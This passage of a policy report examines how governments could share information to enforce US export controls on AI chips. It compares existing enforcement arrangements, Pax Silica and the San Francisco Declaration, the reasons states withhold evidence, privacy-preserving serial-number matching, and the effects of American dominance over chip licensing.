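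### Smaller enforcement groups

Smaller groups avoid the veto by leaving out the countries most likely to use it. On 28 June 2023, the Five Eyes countries announced that they would exchange information on export-control violations, including trends in how buyers obtain goods illegally. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they wanted the exchange to lead to joint investigations, detentions and penalties, and to publicly naming companies that divert goods. The partners do not appear to have published a count of resulting cases, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge has changed. The group includes none of the Asian hub states in the known diversion cases.

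The United States, Japan and South Korea have a similar arrangement called the Disruptive Technology Protection Network. It grew out of their leaders' summit at Camp David in August 2023, and officials held the network's first summit in Washington in April 2024. It connects the American Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint team from the Justice and Commerce departments, with Japanese and South Korean enforcement agencies. Japan makes chip-making equipment and South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, so the network suits cases in which an engineer or supplier passes on manufacturing secrets. It is less useful for finding a server in Johor, because Malaysia is not a member. This network, too, has no public record of results.

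The priority list for Russia involves less secrecy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a list of the goods Russian weapons makers needed most. By 2024 it contained 50 customs codes in several tiers, with integrated circuits in the top tier. The partners published the list, so banks, sellers and customs officers anywhere could check a transaction against it without seeing any case files.

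The Kyiv School of Economics found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 was only about 10% below its level before the controls, but prices had risen sharply. An institute at the Bank of Finland later estimated that Russian buyers paid 87% more for controlled goods from China in 2024 than in 2021, while prices for the same goods sold elsewhere rose by 9%. Russia was therefore getting fewer goods than the import totals suggest. Neither study separates the effect of the shared list from that of the export controls and sanctions behind it.

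An equivalent list for AI chips would need more precise codes. The first six digits of a customs code mean the same thing in every country that uses the international system, but the six-digit code for processors covers ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Declared value could help distinguish the two. Barath Harithas calculated in CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (2024) that 609 H100s fit into one small freight box. At the price he uses, about $40,000 each, the box would be worth $24.4 million. A customs computer could easily flag that value if the sender declared it honestly.

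### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The newest body is Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. By the summer of 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian countries to have signed its founding declaration. Malaysia, where Singapore lost track of the servers in its fraud case, is not a member.

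Pax Silica deals mainly with investment and supply. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* also recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. "Respective" means that the policies are each member's own, so Singapore can sign the declaration and still decline to enforce American export controls.

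On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, was not among them, although it had joined Pax Silica by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

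The signatories agreed on a definition of sensitive technologies. These are goods, software, materials, knowledge and components, and the means of producing them, that are essential to supply chains for "super intelligence", the American government's current term for AI. To qualify, a technology must meet at least one of two tests, according to the text that Tulsa Today reprinted:

- Its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
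- Its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic or national security.

This definition is broad enough to include all three kinds of event in this report. "Theft" would cover stolen weights, "illicit transfer" would cover diverted chips, and "acquisition by hostile actors" could cover a takeover. But the declaration lists no items or performance thresholds, so a customs officer could not use it to decide whether a particular server is covered.

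The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and security and resilience. None is explicitly about enforcing export controls, although the supply-chain and security groups could take up the issue.

The Pax Silica declaration does not require signatories to report diversions. It also has no common data format, deadline, national contact points, confidentiality rule or secretariat. Business Today reported that Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica at the State Department, said it would let signatories share information on where supply chains need diversification. Diversification means finding alternative suppliers, which is a different task from tracing a diverted server.

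The closest thing to a data system in Pax Silica is a proposed project called Silicon Highway. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build a cargo-verification platform, starting in Panama, far from the Southeast Asian routes in the known cases. The platform would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use cryptography to verify shipments, and direct inspectors to risky cargo. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing put estimated total funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a 3 December article from a small news site, could not confirm that anyone had won the contract by 17 November.

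### Nuclear material and North Korea

Governments that disagree on much else still report lost and stolen radioactive material to one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, has run an Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. Each participating country names a contact point, which fills in a standard form when material goes missing or turns up in the wrong place, and the agency passes the report to the other participants. Reporting is voluntary, and the agency counts an incident only if the country concerned confirms it.

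By the end of 2024, 145 countries were taking part, and the database held 4,390 confirmed incidents going back to 1993. Only 353 of these, about 8%, involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Many of the others were losses or careless disposal. A database of AI chips would probably also collect many reports unrelated to smuggling, such as a stolen delivery van or an inventory mistake, so it would need similar categories to separate them.

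The form and the contact points would transfer easily. Malaysia could report a seizure of 20 servers, including their model names and serial numbers, without agreeing that American export law applies on its territory. Consistent reports would also give researchers a better starting point than the mix of indictments and journalism that Epoch AI used, though they would not show how much smuggling goes undetected.

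Relying on states to confirm incidents would be a weakness. Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations in the Megaspeed case, so it would have had nothing to confirm. Almost every government wants to know about loose radioactive material, but many see nothing wrong with selling a chip to a Chinese university. The process would also be far too slow to stop stolen weights from being copied, and it would require laboratories to tell their governments first.

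The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace a UN panel of experts that had reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal that March. The team published reports on arms trade between North Korea and Russia in May 2025, and on North Korean cybercrime and remote IT workers in October 2025.

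The team's experience suggests that a coalition can keep publishing evidence after a veto. A similar team for AI chips could combine company records, shipping data and declassified intelligence in a public report that non-members such as Malaysia could read. But the North Korea team monitors UN resolutions that bind every UN member, including Russia. AI chip controls come from the United States and some of its partners, so a report could not accuse other countries of breaking a common rule. Publication also warns smugglers and can complicate a prosecution, so it suits smuggling patterns and closed cases better than shipments still in transit.

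### Proposals for AI chips

Harithas proposed small regional units in which a few BIS experts would work alongside customs officers seconded from countries in the region. They would share intelligence, assess which shipments were risky, and help intercept and investigate them. A Malaysian officer in such a unit could search Malaysia's import records and tell a Singaporean colleague whether a shipment had arrived. Each officer would still have to follow their own country's disclosure laws, but the unit would save them the time of finding the right person in another country.

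The units would have trouble with false records and dishonest officials. Customs databases do not show resales within a country, and Harithas himself identifies bribery as one of the main ways to get chips past customs. Officers might need access to individual records rather than whole databases, and every search might need to be logged.

He also wants BIS to approve logistics companies in advance and require them to report monthly on shipments that have not arrived within two to four weeks. A report could reach BIS almost two months after the goods left. This reporting would also not reveal the method alleged in the Super Micro case, where the servers reached the buyer before anyone repacked them for China.

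Other proposals would create a larger institution. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a technology policy researcher, argued for a new export-control group of like-minded technology producers. It would resemble CoCom but have broader aims than the existing groups, and Russia would have no veto. Unless it also admitted the hub states that chips pass through, it would, like Wassenaar, send warnings to producers but not to those states. Chung's proposed intelligence arrangement has the same gap.

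Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in 2023, as part of a system for checking whether developers follow rules on training large models. A directory that several governments could search would show who was last responsible for a missing chip. It would be more useful than CNAS's register of resales if a chip had passed through several countries, because officials would not have to ask BIS for each record. But someone would have to verify the entries, and no government has offered to run such a directory.

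### The designs side by side

| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Must they share it? | Who keeps the data | Who can act | How a member can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950 to 1994 | The United States and allies; 16 members in 1988 | Requests for exceptions; reports of List III sales | By informal agreement | Member governments and a small Paris office | Each government | Veto an exception or disregard a decision |
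| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 countries, including Russia | Licence refusals; totals of some approved sales | Yes, but as a political commitment | Member governments and a secretariat in Vienna | Each government | License the sale anyway and notify the others |
| Five Eyes pledge | Five countries | Violations and smuggling methods | No published duty | Each country's agencies | Each country's agencies | Not answer |
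| US–Japan–South Korea network | Three countries | Enforcement information and methods | No published duty | Each country's agencies | Each country's agencies | Not answer |
| Russia priority list | The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan | A public list of customs codes | No duty to share case files | No central case file | Customs services, banks and sellers | Not enforce the list |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Not yet specified | No | No common store so far | Each government | Stay out of a working group |
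| IAEA database | 145 countries at the end of 2024 | Confirmed incidents | No | The IAEA | Each government | Not report or confirm an incident |
| North Korea monitoring team | 11 countries | Evidence for public reports | No | Member governments | Each government | Withhold evidence |

None of these arrangements can order a company in another country to stop a shipment, so a warning is useful only if it reaches a government that can. An arrangement's structure affects how soon the warning reaches that government.

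### One shipment, three designs

Suppose a trading company in Singapore buys 64 servers with eight H100s each. It has a BIS licence because it promised that a data centre in Johor would install all of them. Each server uses about 10 kilowatts, so the building needs:

64 × 10 = 640 kilowatts

According to its records, the local electricity company has only 200 kilowatts to spare, enough for 20 servers. Twenty servers have arrived in Johor, and the other 44 are in a warehouse in Singapore. A Malaysian official sees the power figures and becomes suspicious.

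In a hub-and-spoke design, every country reports to one centre, which here would be BIS. The Malaysian official sends the power figures to Washington. BIS looks up the licence, sees that the trader promised to install 64 servers, and tells the manufacturer to stop further deliveries. No one else could cut off the supply so directly. However, BIS cannot seize the 44 servers in Singapore, so it has to tell the Singapore police about them and about the trader's false promise. If BIS keeps the case to itself, as Commerce did at first with Megaspeed, the trader has time to empty the warehouse.

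The hub also needs enough staff to read the information it receives. CNAS found in 2025 that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though its duties had grown. Smugglers had probably made profits of more than twice that annual budget from three reported schemes.

In a peer network, the Malaysian official can call Singapore directly, and officers could be at the warehouse the same day if they have legal grounds to enter. But the official does not yet know that the warehouse exists. The number of servers and the promised address are in the American licence file, so the official may have to ask several governments before finding the one with the missing fact. A network also needs many more connections than a hub. If *n* countries all deal directly with one another, the number of pairs is:

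*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration would need 45 connections to share information directly with one another, or nine if one of them acted as a hub. Twenty-four countries would need 276, or 23 with a hub. A common agreement on confidentiality and permitted uses would spare those 24 countries from negotiating 276 separate agreements, but officials would still have to know whom to contact.

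A neutral clearing house would receive routine records before anyone became suspicious. The manufacturer would submit the number of servers and the installation address when it took the order, and the electricity company would submit the building's spare capacity. The clearing house would compare the 640 kilowatts the servers need with the 200 the building has to spare, and could alert contact points in all three countries before the first server left the United States. The contact points would then exchange the details through the usual legal channels.

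The clearing house could also compare serial numbers without holding them in readable form if companies submitted a hash of each number. An ordinary hash would not keep the numbers secret, because a ten-digit serial number has only 10 billion possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but not anyone who held the key.

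The alert might be false, for example if the data centre had already ordered a larger power connection. The clearing house would also have no power to stop the sale or enter the warehouse. BIS would have to stop the supplier and Singapore would have to secure the servers, so a clearing house would need the other two designs as well. No such clearing house exists yet, and companies would have to send it records of all their orders, most of them innocent.

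All three designs also need the power figures from Johor. If Malaysia will not release them, BIS and the Singapore police get no warning, and the clearing house sees an ordinary order for 64 servers.

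## Why do partners hold information back?

Singapore's authorities impounded Alice Huang's passport in June 2025 and kept it for eight months while they asked the United States for help with the Megaspeed investigation. A source in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* said that by February 2026 the police had not charged her with a crime and had to return the passport. The source called officials in Washington "not forthcoming". In November 2026 Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said that the two governments had agreed to keep lines of communication open on the investigations (AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026)), though this does not necessarily mean that they will share evidence.

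The US government has not explained why it held information back. Better-documented cases, mostly from outside the chip trade, show what usually stops governments and companies from sharing.

### Protecting sources

Intelligence agencies worry that a disclosure will reveal how they learned something. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson recount in *Secrets in Global Governance* that Bosnian Serbs then returned to the sites, destroyed the graves and scattered the evidence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they kept the information secret.

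The danger of sharing evidence depends on how easily the target can adapt if he finds out about it. A smuggler who learns that someone is intercepting his calls can change phones in a day, but he cannot easily hide how much electricity a data centre uses. Agencies can therefore share evidence about buildings and power supplies more safely than evidence from an informant.

Originator control can prevent sharing even when the agency that holds the information wants to share it. In 2009 the British government asked judges to keep secret seven paragraphs about how the United States had treated Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee who had lived in Britain. The paragraphs summarised what the CIA had told British intelligence, and the government argued that the United States might share less if a British court published them. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in February 2010, partly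 because an American court had already made the treatment public. In 2013 Parliament changed the law to stop courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence in this kind of case.

For AI chips, originator control mainly causes delay. If Australia told BIS about a trader in Johor, BIS would need Australia's consent before it warned Malaysia, and the servers could leave in the meantime.

### Trade secrets and lost business

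During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for details of their inventories, orders and customers. South Korea's government expressed concern about the scope of the request. TSMC responded but said it had given no data about individual customers, which is the information a diversion investigator would need most.

A refusal of this kind is hard to interpret. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipbuilders' input costs, saying the figures would help their competitors. Carnegie and Carson point out that the EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real secrets or hiding evidence against itself.

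American companies may distrust their own government too. Chung, who wants to place intelligence officers inside BIS, concedes that firms might then suspect spy agencies of using their data. Firms that suspected this might report fewer possible violations to BIS.

A country or company that shares information can also lose customers. According to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026), when the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared that Beijing would retaliate and firms with many Chinese customers would suffer. In October 2025 China barred its companies and citizens from dealing with TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them. TechInsights had recently reported finding TSMC components in Huawei's AI processors. China's commerce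 ministry listed TechInsights with other companies and accused the group of offences that included helping foreign governments suppress Chinese firms.

Confidential channels reduce this risk. Chung says some states have been willing to tell intelligence partners about illicit activity that they would not discuss publicly for fear of a political or economic backlash.

### Misuse and embarrassment

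A sender may also doubt that the recipient will use a tip properly. In 2002 Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information linking Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Islamic extremism, without attaching the usual limits on its use. American authorities detained Arar in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry cleared him in 2006 and found that the Americans had very likely relied on the police information.

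Governments have similar doubts about international bodies. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes a leak of an intelligence document at the IAEA and Russia's doubts about how the agency would use tips from its members.

Embarrassment can be enough to keep a company quiet. DigiNotar, a Dutch firm, issued the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In July 2011 it discovered a break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public or the Dutch government. It had missed at least one certificate, for Google, which attackers used to spy on people in Iran. The case became public in late August after an Iranian user noticed the certificate, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month. An AI laboratory whose weights have been stolen has a similar reason to hope it can deal with the problem privately.

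A government may also fear that publicising violations will weaken its rules. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations reveals how common they are, so governments that enforce rules on nuclear weapons disclose violations selectively. Detailed reports of chip smuggling could likewise persuade other traders that the controls are easy to evade.

### What research says about keeping secrets

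Carnegie and Carson call the underlying problem a disclosure dilemma. A government faces it when sharing information would help expose a violator or clear an innocent party, but would also let others adapt in ways that harm that government.

Carnegie and Carson argue that removing sensitive details before sharing information often fails because the recipient cannot check the claim and knows that the sender has an interest in the outcome. Malaysia's trade minister raised a similar objection when he asked to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. A name and address alone may be enough to start an inquiry but will not convince a sceptical government.

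Carnegie and Carson propose giving the details only to an international organisation that can protect them. Its experts check the claim against other evidence and publish their conclusions without the secret details. They examined this idea in four fields:

- The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential information. The United States then shared intelligence that helped prosecutors to indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.
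- The IAEA began accepting members' intelligence about one another in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that better protection led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.
- Confidentiality reforms at the World Trade Organization led to more disclosures of sensitive business information and more trade in the industries where such information matters most.
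- At the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, leaks and a loss of legitimacy weakened confidentiality. Carnegie and Carson argue that greater openness can make such a body less able to uphold its rules.

These results are good evidence that protection encourages sharing, but they probably do not measure its effect precisely, because the case studies compare organisations before and after a reform, when other things were changing too. For example, Iraq's programme alarmed governments enough that some might have given the IAEA more intelligence even under the old rules. Acton (2014) reaches a compatible conclusion in *International Verification and Intelligence*, where he considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms-control agreements, despite the risks it creates for both the agencies and the inspectors.

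Governments can still share selectively when their intelligence is kept confidential. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other member does. As a result, the agency has examined Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. A confidential chip database that relied on American tips could have the same bias.

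### When does a hub state report?

Suppose officials in a hub state discover that a local company has diverted servers. If they consider only what happens after a report, they should tell the United States when:

*G* > *L* + *p* × *P*

*G* is the expected gain from cooperation, such as faster licences or help with the investigation. *L* is the trade the state would lose, *P* is the size of a possible American penalty, and *p* is the chance that Washington will use the report to impose that penalty.

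Silence has a cost too. If there is a chance *d* that the United States discovers the case anyway and imposes the same penalty, a report also removes that risk. The full condition is:

*G* + *d* × *P* > *L* + *p* × *P*

The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, and sets lost trade at 30 throughout.

| Gain (*G*) | Penalty (*P*) | Chance that silence is discovered (*d*) | Chance that a report brings a penalty (*p*) | Left side | Right side | Result |
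|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | – | – | 20 | 30 | Silent |
| 20 | 100 | 40% | 10% | 20 + 40 = 60 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Reports |
| 40 | None | – | – | 40 | 30 | Reports |
| 40 | 100 | 10% | 40% | 40 + 10 = 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 | Silent |

The penalty makes the reluctant state report and the willing one stay silent. Depending on whether *d* or *p* is greater, a larger penalty encourages reporting when silence is the riskier choice and discourages it when reporting is riskier. Reporting is riskier in the last row, where doubling the penalty changes the comparison to 60 against 110.

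The real values are unknown, but hub states may well be closer to the last row. Epoch AI's median assumption was that investigators and journalists had detected a quarter of smuggling, but a case that a state reports officially is certain to be noticed. A country that reports ten cases can also look worse than a neighbour that reports none, which matters when American licensing depends partly on a country's record.

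The model treats the state as one decision-maker, although a report may help the police and hurt the trade ministry. It also assumes that officials already know about the diversion, but they may decide not to inspect the data centre if they expect a report to bring a penalty.

### Making it safer to share

Governments have tried several ways to make partners more willing to share information. One is to limit who sees the most sensitive details. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, American officials let a Dutch prosecutor and Dutch military intelligence view secret data about the missile's path. The United States then supplied a separate report for use in criminal proceedings. In a chip case, the United States might give Malaysian customs only an address and serial numbers, and show one vetted prosecutor how it obtained them. This approach works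 only if the sender trusts someone in the receiving country.

The protection does not have to be perfect. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to break into some of its systems. The members still found the systems useful because most other states could not get in.

The Yugoslavia tribunal also limited how its prosecutors could use information. Governments could supply some of it only as a lead, which prosecutors could use to find other evidence but could not disclose without consent. A hub state might similarly let BIS use a report to trace servers but not to set the country's licensing terms. But officials cannot forget what they have read, which makes such a limit difficult to apply. Chung suggests separating the BIS staff who deal with companies from those who work with intelligence agencies, and the same could be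 done for reports from partner governments.

Protection for self-reporting lowers *p*. In the last row of the table, cutting *p* from 40% to 5% would reduce the right side to 35, and the state would report. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days to a safety system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the protection excludes crimes and accidents. South Korea offers a partial precedent between governments. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, and the agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council. Any protection for hub states would have to exclude officials who helped the smugglers. Otherwise, those officials could wait for a shipment to leave and then report it to protect themselves.

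Partners also need to hear what happened to their tips. Learning that a tip led to a seizure gives them a reason to send another, and if the tip was wrong, they can correct the file. Prosecutors often cannot discuss an open case, but they can confirm that they received a request and say when they will next reply.

A joint team can make this contact routine. The team that investigated the downing of flight MH17 had members from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Ukraine and Malaysia, who could share evidence directly instead of sending a formal request for each item. Members can still disagree, though. When the team announced charges against four suspects in 2019, Malaysia's prime minister dismissed the case as political.

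An outside auditor can reassure partners when one government holds most of the data. Since 2010, an agreement has let the US Treasury search certain international bank-transfer records that it receives from Europe. An overseer appointed by the European Commission works in Washington and can block individual searches. But in 2011, Europol's data-protection supervisors found the Treasury's requests for data too abstract to check properly. An auditor of chip records would need to see the reason for each search as well as a log of it.

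### Comparing lists without revealing them

Partners can run some checks without handing over their records. Suppose a server maker has a list of serial numbers for 10,000 servers it has sold, and a customs service has a list for 400 servers it has found in a warehouse. Neither wants to reveal the entries that don't match. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets them learn which serial numbers appear on both lists and how long each list is, but nothing else.

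In one version, each side has a secret key that works like a padlock:

1. Both sides convert every serial number into a large number by the same public rule.
2. The customs service locks its 400 numbers with its key and sends them to the server maker. The server maker adds its own lock and returns them in the same order.
3. The server maker locks its 10,000 numbers, shuffles them and sends them to the customs service, which adds the second lock.
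4. The customs service looks for numbers that are identical under both locks. It then tells the server maker which serial numbers matched.

This works because the order of the locks makes no difference. If a serial number becomes 5 and the two keys are 3 and 4:

(5³)⁴ = (5⁴)³ = 5¹² = 244,140,625

Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after a division, so working backwards to a key is impractical. If 37 numbers match, the customs service learns nothing about the server maker's other 9,963 sales, and the server maker does not see the other 363 numbers from the warehouse.

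Ordinary hashes would not give this protection when serial numbers are easy to guess. If only the last five digits vary, the customs service could hash all 100,000 possibilities and identify all 10,000 sales. With private set intersection, it cannot test a guess without the server maker's key.

The inspecting side could still cheat by entering guessed serial numbers instead of ones it had found. If a tenth of the possible numbers belong to sold servers, 400 random guesses would reveal about 40 sales. The two sides would need to limit the number of entries and let an auditor check the entries against the inspection records.

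No cryptography can correct a false entry. The alleged Super Micro replicas would have passed even a perfectly secure comparison.

### When a tip is wrong

Honest mistakes can cast suspicion on innocent companies. If clerks mistype one of the last five digits in 1% of the 400 warehouse numbers, each of those four entries has about a one-in-ten chance of matching a server that someone else bought lawfully. Ten such lists would produce about four false matches. A check digit, like the one at the end of a credit-card number, would catch most of these errors.

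Location checks can be wrong too. Tang and Tran report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that early versions can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, so they may flag a lawful chip near a border or miss a diverted one. Members of their working group recommended using the results to decide which chips to investigate first. Under that approach, a suspicious reading would justify visiting the data centre but not cutting off its supplies.

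A firm can suffer serious damage before it has a chance to respond. The Straits Times reports that companies on the Entity List may struggle to get spare parts and that BIS treats any transaction with them as a red flag. A listed company can ask to be removed, but the committee that runs the list must agree unanimously, whereas it can add a company by majority vote.

Some companies clear their names. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to China's military. The department's evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder. A federal judge blocked the designation in March, and the department agreed to remove the company in May. Xiaomi could afford an American lawsuit, but a small cloud company in Johor might go out of business before it could clear its name.

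Governments that exchange tips would need rules for withdrawing them. The sender could say how reliable it thinks each tip is, and the tip could expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the sender renews it with new evidence. Recipients could record everyone they pass each tip to, so that corrections reach the same people. The sender would also have to say whether a supplier should stop a sale or only ask more questions.

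The United Nations has a stronger appeal procedure for people on its al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list. An independent ombudsperson reviews each request for removal. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the responsible Security Council committee unanimously disagrees or a member refers the case to the full Council. However, the ombudsperson can see secret evidence only if the government that supplied it agrees, and an equivalent for AI chips would face the same problem.

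## What follows from United States dominance?

American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. A company that it blacklists by mistake has to argue its case in Washington, even if all its servers are in Malaysia. Other governments can investigate, negotiate or complain, but a country that wants the chips has to accept the US conditions, many of which now concern information.

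### Where the power comes from

Chip designers can set conditions before any government gets involved. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so an operator in Johor may tell an American company more about its customers than it tells the Malaysian government.

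Buyers have few alternatives to American chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use Huawei's AI chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. BIS had warned the week before that using those chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

The foreign direct product rule extends American authority to goods that never enter the United States. In December 2024 BIS went further, claiming authority over foreign chip-making machines containing any American chip and telling exporters to presume that every foreign chip-making machine contained one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries from these rules. A government could therefore keep American licensing officers out of its companies' sales by adopting similar controls.

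Licensing lets BIS bargain with governments about their own laws. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited many countries to 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 to 2027. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100% if its government committed to protecting the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In H100s, the basic limit was:

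790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A security commitment could therefore have raised the quota by up to 49,900 H100s. The November 2026 rule has no such quota, but suppliers need a licence to ship to the five named countries. To get one, they need buyers in Singapore to disclose what will happen to the products and who will ultimately use them, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

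An American blacklisting can also change what another government does. After BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, Malaysia promised to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed firms, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia was still conducting its own inquiries at the time, and it disputed that all three firms the United States had called Malaysian were Malaysian.

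Control over access to the dollar also gives the United States power. International dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which gives US prosecutors authority over many foreign banks. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. A November 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, called for a comparable case in export controls. A bank that feared such a penalty would have a strong reason to ask a chip trader for invoices and customer names before handling a payment. No bank appears to have paid a penalty close to that size over AI chips.

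### The case for American leadership

A system run from Washington starts with the most useful records. BIS can ask Nvidia for its sales records, as it did in the Megaspeed investigation. It will now also learn from licence applications and monthly reports about nearly every lawful shipment of advanced chips to the five countries. No other government could assemble that information from its own files.

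The United States can also act without others' agreement. BIS announced its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Business Times reported that by early December shipments to Singapore were stalling while companies checked their paperwork, even for some products that were neither coming from the United States nor going there. A similar control in the Wassenaar Arrangement would have needed the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Speed still depends on political will, since BIS did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying it.

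American pressure also seems to have led hub states to act. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In early July Bloomberg reported that Washington was planning restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and ten days later Malaysia began requiring permits for chips leaving the country. Malaysia also had its reputation with investors to protect, but the timing makes it likely that American pressure mattered.

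Concentrating on Southeast Asia makes sense. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who criticised the wording of the Megaspeed listing, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He supports the November rule but expects smugglers to move to other countries. He wants the US government at least to be able to see any AI chip purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world.

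### The case against it

McGuire's proposal would give the United States even more information, and partners would have no vote on how it used the data. If Singapore told BIS that a local trader had resold 50 servers, BIS could trace the servers, blacklist the trader or treat the report as a reason to be stricter with other Singapore companies. Foreign governments, like companies, can comment on the November rule, but American agencies decide on licence applications.

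The rule also favours American companies. If Amazon builds a data centre in São Paulo, its chip supplier only has to file monthly reports, while a Brazilian competitor has to wait for a licence. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says this could create unequal competition, raise costs and harm universities and research centres, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

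Companies in Southeast Asia can still rent computing power from American cloud providers. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule mainly hurts the region's hopes of hosting the computers itself. He expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and says lenders will hold back if a developer cannot tell them when its chips will arrive.

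A security argument for treating American companies differently is that US prosecutors can reach a parent company in Seattle more easily than one in Singapore. But an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. Hao Global, which smuggled chips in Operation Gatekeeper, was based in the Houston area.

Even the exempt companies may build less abroad. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). If he imposed it, Indonesia could lose American investment as well as easy access to chips for its own companies.

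### Singapore in November

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day BIS named it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. By then Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for 21 months and had allowed American officials to check the company's site.

Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, spoke on 17 November to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, which had just imposed a licence requirement on Singapore. According to Singapore's account in CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, both acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" and agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore's continued access to American technology.

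Singapore is the only one of the five countries that signed the declaration, which has ten signatories. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, another signatory and trading hub, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. Holland & Knight note that transactions involving only certain pre-approved entities there need no licence.

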